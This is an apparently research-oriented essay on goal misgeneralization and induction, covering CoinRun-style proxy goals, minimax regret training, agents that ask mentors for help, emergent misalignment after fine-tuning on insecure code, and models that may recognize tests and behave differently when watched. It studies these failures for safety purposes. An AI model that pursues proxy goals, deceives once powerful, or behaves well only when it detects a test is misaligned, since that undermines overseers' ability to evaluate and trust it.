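A preference for simple rules would make "tell the truth until a certain midnight" less likely than "tell the truth", because the date is an extra complication. It would help less against proxy goals, since running right is probably simpler than finding a coin wherever it is. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents pick up to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they either depend on simpler features or are denser, meaning that the agent gets feedback on its progress more often.

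A simpler proxy can even win when it fits the training data slightly worse. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain this with a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. Let $u$ be a simple unintended solution and $v$ a more complex intended one. Write $\ell$ for a solution's average loss, which measures how badly it fits the data, and $\lambda$ for its complexity. After $n$ training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the simple solution is approximately

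$$(\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\log n - (\ell_u - \ell_v)\,n.$$

The first term favors the unintended solution for its simplicity and grows slowly with the amount of data, while the second counts against it for its worse fit and grows in proportion to the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that the complexities differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01. At 1,000 examples the expression is about 69 − 10 = 59, which strongly favors the unintended solution. The terms are equal at about 9,100 examples, and beyond that the intended solution is favored. So even if enough data would favor the intended solution, a training set may be too small to produce it.

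The formula describes Bayesian inference over a network's parameters, which differs from ordinary training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues that suggests ordinary training has a similar effect. Small networks similar to language models, trained on statistical estimation problems, first approached a simpler solution and later settled on a more complex and more accurate one. However, the simpler solution generalized, while the later one had memorized the training problems. A preference for simplicity can help or hurt, depending on the task.

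### What could justify a bias

Ebtekar and colleagues show that defending a bias by its past success raises the same problem one level up. Suppose that in every past problem the learner eventually found out the complete rule, and that simple rules were right each time. The next problem's rule is still unobserved. If we count the possible sequences of problems as before, equally many of those that fit the record continue with each possible rule. Preferring the sequences in which simple rules keep working requires a further bias.

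They also give an evolutionary version, in which each creature in an infinite population is born with one rule on the numbers 0 to 18, and every rule is equally common. Each day a creature survives only if its rule returns the number it receives. The creatures that survive the first three days, when the numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all give the right answers for those numbers. On the fourth day the number is new, and only one in 19 of them survives, the same rate as chance. Selection has not produced a bias toward the rule $x$, because the population had no useful bias to start with.

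Simplicity is also a weak justification because it depends on the language used to describe the rules. In a language with a one-letter word for the cubic rule in the table, that rule would be simpler than many ordinary ones. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace simplicity with accessibility, which they measure by the length of the shortest program that produces a rule, given all the information already available, including existing software. They study an ideal predictor that combines the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code already contains additional information about the data it must predict.

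The theorem guarantees that no realistic method would do substantially better than the ideal predictor, though the ideal predictor may still be wrong. No computer can carry out the full calculation, and the theorem does not show that a particular trained agent has the intended goal.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a more modest answer. They argue that many standard learning algorithms need two inputs, the data and a model, which is a family of rules chosen by the user. One can reasonably require only that such an algorithm do as well as possible relative to that model. In the modulo-19 example, suppose the user assumes that the rule has the form $ax + b$. The observations at 4 and 8 then establish that the rule is $x$ and the answer at 0 is 0. A user who assumes the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$ can derive the cubic rule from the same two observations, and the answer at 0 is then 9. Both families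 contain 361 rules, so choosing a small family does not determine the answer. If the user allows all polynomials up to the third degree, 19 rules fit all three observations, one for each possible answer at 0.

On this view, we are justified in trusting a learned rule as far as we are justified in trusting the model. This is useful when the model is explicit and people can check it against what they know about the task. It is less useful for a large neural network, which can represent almost any rule. Which rule the network learns then depends in large part on the inductive bias of the network and its training, which nobody has stated as an assumption.

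Norton thinks that facts about the world can often favor one rule over another that fits the data equally well. In his view, Goodman's argument works only if green and grue are symmetrical in every relevant respect, and outside contrived cases they are not. For instance, an emerald gets its color from traces of metals such as chromium, and nothing known about chromium depends on when someone first examines the stone. One could try to restore the symmetry by rewriting all of science in grue-like terms, but Norton suspects that the result would be the same science in a different notation, with no factual difference between the hypotheses. He does not claim to have solved the older problem that any pattern can continue in many ways.

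The two rules modulo 19 are not quite symmetrical either. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can easily write a program that picks the rule $x$ after the first observation and then predicts the next two correctly. Nobody has a practical way to pick the cubic rule before seeing all three observations, because its formula has those observations built into it.

Arvan's rules differ in a similar way, since a model that lies once it has gained power must detect that it has gained power. Researchers could in principle look for the mechanism that detects this. Shah and colleagues make a related reply to the no-free-lunch theorem. They accept that complete robustness may be impossible to guarantee, but expect the worst failures to come from models that deceive people. Such a model must in some sense know that its behavior is unwanted, so researchers can look for that knowledge without ruling out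 every possible failure.

### When the data favor the intended goal

CoinRun is a case of strict underdetermination. The coin never moved in training, so "go to the coin" and "go right" would have earned the same reward, and only the agent's inductive bias could determine which goal it learned. In three other experiments from the 2022 papers, the training data did contain evidence for the intended goal, but the agents kept a proxy anyway.

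Shah and colleagues built a small grid world that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

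The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on episodes of 200 steps. These agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps, though they still collected some apples. Agents trained on 100 steps had seen enough situations without monsters to behave almost exactly like those trained on 200.

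The short training episodes contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. The agents sometimes ate apples and earned points for them, but they never earned points for picking up shields. Somebody reading a log of the rewards could have worked out that shields are useless without monsters. But training adjusts an agent's behavior to earn more reward, and preferring shields reduced the reward very little while monsters were nearly always there.

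Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a maze with keys and chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because they gave more frequent signs of progress than chests.

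In the third experiment, an agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and made the region larger from one training run to the next. An agent that just went to the corner would now miss some of the cheese in training. Agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze as the region grew, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

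That result could still come from agents whose goal the data had not ruled out. An agent could head for the upper right and look for cheese only once it got there. It would find all the cheese in training but fail when the cheese was in the lower left. The larger region ruled out the crudest proxy but not this more refined one.

All three experiments show that training can include evidence for the intended goal and still not produce that goal. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose the shifts to expose a proxy. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their own examples, and suggest measuring the frequency directly by changing features that were fixed in training and recording what fraction of the changes lead to goal misgeneralization.

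## What further evidence helps, in game agents and in language models

If an agent learned a proxy goal because some feature never changed in training, the obvious remedy is to vary that feature. In CoinRun, when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and randomizing more levels helped more. Shah and colleagues also found that training with randomly placed coins prevented the failure.

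Varying the training data helps only with features that somebody thought to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had set up the problem themselves. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the pandemic, whose designers would have had no particular reason to include users who refuse to meet in restaurants. When a user named Alice asks for a video call, the assistant talks her into the restaurant anyway by assuring her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Their other examples of features that stay fixed during training include cheap clean water in rich countries and the fact that quantum computers haven't replaced ordinary ones. They also worry that if one such feature changes and a few AI systems fail as a result, those failures will make the world less like the training data for all the other systems, which may then fail too.

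### Training where the agent does worst

Even when training includes situations that separate the intended goal from the proxy, these may be too rare to matter. Suppose 1% of levels separate the two goals, and an agent pursuing the proxy scores 0 on those levels and 1, the maximum, on all others. Its average score is 0.99. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops at any policy with an average within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at this one.

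*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the share of separating levels is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$ within which training stops, some policy that training could return will pursue the proxy when deployed. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will return that policy, which depends on the inductive bias.

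They propose to judge a policy instead by its regret, the best possible score on a level minus the policy's score there. The proxy policy's regret is 0.01 on average but 1 on a separating level. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret would therefore train the agent on separating levels. This method is called minimax regret because training minimizes the maximum regret the adversary can find.

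The proof that this works is short. The agent can see which level it is in, so there is a policy that does as well as possible on every level and has no regret anywhere. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal has a regret $G(\pi;\theta)$ of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level $\theta$. Its average regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ for any mix of levels $\Lambda$:

$$\sum_{\theta} \Lambda(\theta)\, G(\pi;\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

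Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the adversary could have picked any level that occurs in use, and that the reward was right on the levels it did pick. Under these assumptions, how often each kind of level occurs in use no longer matters. The first assumption may fail, since a designer who never thought of pandemics has probably not built a simulator that contains one.

In practice the adversary is also imperfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds, varying the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. In a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner, ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1%. The most advanced one, which also creates new levels by editing existing ones, generalized correctly in all three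 worlds at every nonzero share tested, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible score on each level.

Without that program, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score from the agent's best score so far on that level. If the agent has never done well there, the estimated regret is small and the adversary moves on to other levels. In a game with keys and chests, this made the editing method worse than ordinary training. When no training level separated the goals, the method succeeded only if someone had allowed edits that could create such levels, such as moving the cheese out of the corner.

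### Asking for help

Another approach is to let the agent meet unfamiliar situations but have it recognize them and ask for help. The 2016 paper already had this aim for models that perform badly on new data. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried it in CoinRun. Their mentor was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The original agent asked for help whenever its choice of action seemed uncertain by some measure.

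Asking for help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked late, after it had reached the far right wall and the level had not ended. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. A detector trained to flag unusual images did better than the measures of uncertainty, but no better than asking at random with a fixed probability at each step.

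To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when the mentor should step in. One helper was given the screen, and it called the mentor in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other was given only the agent's internal representation of the screen. It called the mentor more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), and seemed to be reacting to ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. If so, no method that relies on the agent's internal state could detect that the coin has moved.

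In later experiments, summarized in Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the mentor finished the level once the agent asked for help. The best method was again to ask with a fixed probability at every step, and several established detectors did no better than picking levels at random. A fixed probability works like a loose time limit. At 1% per step, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked after 50 steps and 87% after 200, so it mostly gets help on levels it is failing to finish. Plaut points out that this works only because running past the coin does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, help would often come too late.

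Theory helps to explain what asking for help can achieve. Imagine an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none. Nothing it has observed tells it which is which, and it can't try both. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general, an algorithm with access to a mentor must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give an algorithm that avoids this dilemma under four main assumptions:

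- A mentor is always available and shows what it would do in the current situation.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn (in technical terms, of finite VC or Littlestone dimension).
- The agent can measure how far its situation is from the nearest relevant one in which it asked.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

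They call the last assumption local generalization. Write $\mu(s,a)$ for the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ for the mentor's action there. Then for some constant $L$ and all situations $s$ and $s'$,

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert.$$

Over time, the agent's average reward then approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, but this can take a very long time. The bound on the number of questions in $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten.

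Local generalization plays the same role here as the uniformity of nature does in Hume's argument, and whether it holds depends on how one describes situations. The coin takes up only a few pixels, so two screens that differ in its position are close in pixel distance, although they may call for different actions. The inequality then needs a large $L$, which makes the guarantee weak. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description would place such situations far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description itself. But getting those distances right requires telling which situations are new in a way that matters, and Trinh and colleagues' agent could not do this.

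### Do language models misgeneralize goals?

Plaut writes that, to his knowledge, researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralization only in video games. That is slightly too strong by Shah and colleagues' definition, which also covers Gopher's habit of asking "What's 6?" But Gopher's mistake was harmless and came from ten examples in a prompt, and InstructGPT's shoplifting tips may have been what its raters wanted. Neither case shows a language model competently pursuing a harmful goal after training with a correct reward.

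The best-known case of surprising generalization in language models is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models (trained finished models a little further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The prompts did not ask for insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how such models then praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not do this, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). The effect also largely disappeared when the prompts presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

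The security course matters most for the question of induction. The models were trained on the same code, so nobody could have predicted from the code alone which one would praise dictators. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) recounts how other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of models cheating to get reward.

One explanation, which the same paper credits to Soligo and colleagues, is that a broad change of character is the easier solution for the model. "Behave badly" may be simpler to learn than "write insecure code and otherwise behave well", so this would be another case in which an inductive bias favors an unintended rule. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an experiment that supports the idea that the model already contains something like this character. The paper identifies a small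 set of directions in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Removing activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

The explanation remains disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) notes that researchers have supported competing accounts using different models, data and training setups, so the results don't show which account is right. The kind of misbehavior also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. The paper also cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment depend substantially on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate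 misalignment from a general loss of capability.

Because of this last problem, some of the answers may reflect capability misgeneralization instead. Emergent misalignment also fits the definition of goal misgeneralization poorly because the fine-tuning data were themselves bad, whereas CoinRun's reward was correct. It is better evidence about the observer's inference, since it shows that people can know every example in a fine-tuning set and still fail to foresee what the model will do elsewhere. It is less clear how much this applies to ordinary training. Minder and colleagues argue that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic substitute for the full training process, and they recommend mixing in harmless data.

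### Tests that a model can recognize

Developers try to find such behavior by testing models before releasing them. But a language model, unlike a CoinRun agent, may be able to tell a test from real use. The rules "behave well" and "behave well when tested" lead to the same behavior in every test the model recognizes, so passing those tests is no evidence for one rule over the other. Being tested is then a fixed feature of the evidence, as the coin's position was in the training levels.

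Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. A standard calculation puts its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model classified 950 of them as tests and only 50 as real use, the same calculation gives a limit of about 6% for situations it classifies as real use. Even that limit assumes that the 50 are typical of real use, and the developers may not know which 50 they were.

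This argument doesn't show that any model follows the worse rule. A model can recognize a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Developers can also get more evidence by making tests more realistic, monitoring models in real use, or looking inside a model for signs that it is treating the situation as a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Similarly, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell from the alignment benchmarks companies report whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on those benchmarks.

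### From one model to the next

Anthropic's report, published in August, assesses the risk that misaligned models cause serious harm. In October, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A review of this kind can check a company's reasoning, but it adds little new evidence about how the models behave. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, an argument based on what the models can't yet do.

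A model's limited capability is a good reason to think it is safe, but gives little reason to expect its successors to be safe. Suppose a misaligned model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it tried. Then the risk is at most 1%, even if nobody knows anything about the model's goals. If a stronger model would have a 50% chance, and its goals are just as unknown, the risk could be as high as 50%. An argument that the current model is safe because it is aligned could also apply to the stronger model, but only if there was good evidence of alignment to begin with.

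Anthropic does offer such an argument, based in part on the claim that experience with its earlier models suggests severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the newer ones. This is an induction from few cases. A company may have run millions of tests on each model, but if it has released five generations, it has only five observations of how a generation turns out. After five good generations, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will be bad at one in seven. The rule assumes that every generation has the same unknown chance of being bad.

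Successive models share much of their training method, and so probably much of their inductive bias. If that method has repeatedly produced models that behave well in new situations, that is some evidence about how the next one will behave. But the next model is often larger and trained on different data, and a feature that all its predecessors shared, such as being unable to evade human control, may not hold for it. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

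Experiments support the idea that training history is informative about an agent's preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of a certain shape and color, then trained most of them to reach a second object. They tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that never appeared as goals in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a single score for each object to three quarters of the pairs, and for about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone,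 and it worked for kinds of training history it had not been fitted to.

Results from one set of agents may not hold for another. Brown and Young's agents generalized mainly by shape, while Langosco and colleagues' agent generalized by color, choosing the yellow gem over the red line, even though both were neural networks trained by the same reinforcement learning algorithm to find objects in mazes. For language models, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This is evidence of continuity within one model's training, but predicting a successor's behavior from an earlier model is a larger step. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

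### Measuring how often a changed feature causes failure

Shah and colleagues propose varying fixed features and counting the failures, which would replace some of this guesswork with a frequency. If researchers listed 200 such features, changed them one at a time, and found that 6 of the changes led to goal misgeneralization, the rate would be 3%. That is far more informative than knowing that an example exists.

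The 3% would apply only to the features on the list, not to any that researchers failed to think of. A few of the 200 changes may matter more than all the others, so researchers would also have to report how harmful each failure was. For language models, the list should include signs that the model is being tested. Shah and colleagues also suggest studying how goal misgeneralization changes with scale. Testing successive models on the same list would show how well one generation's rate predicts the next's.
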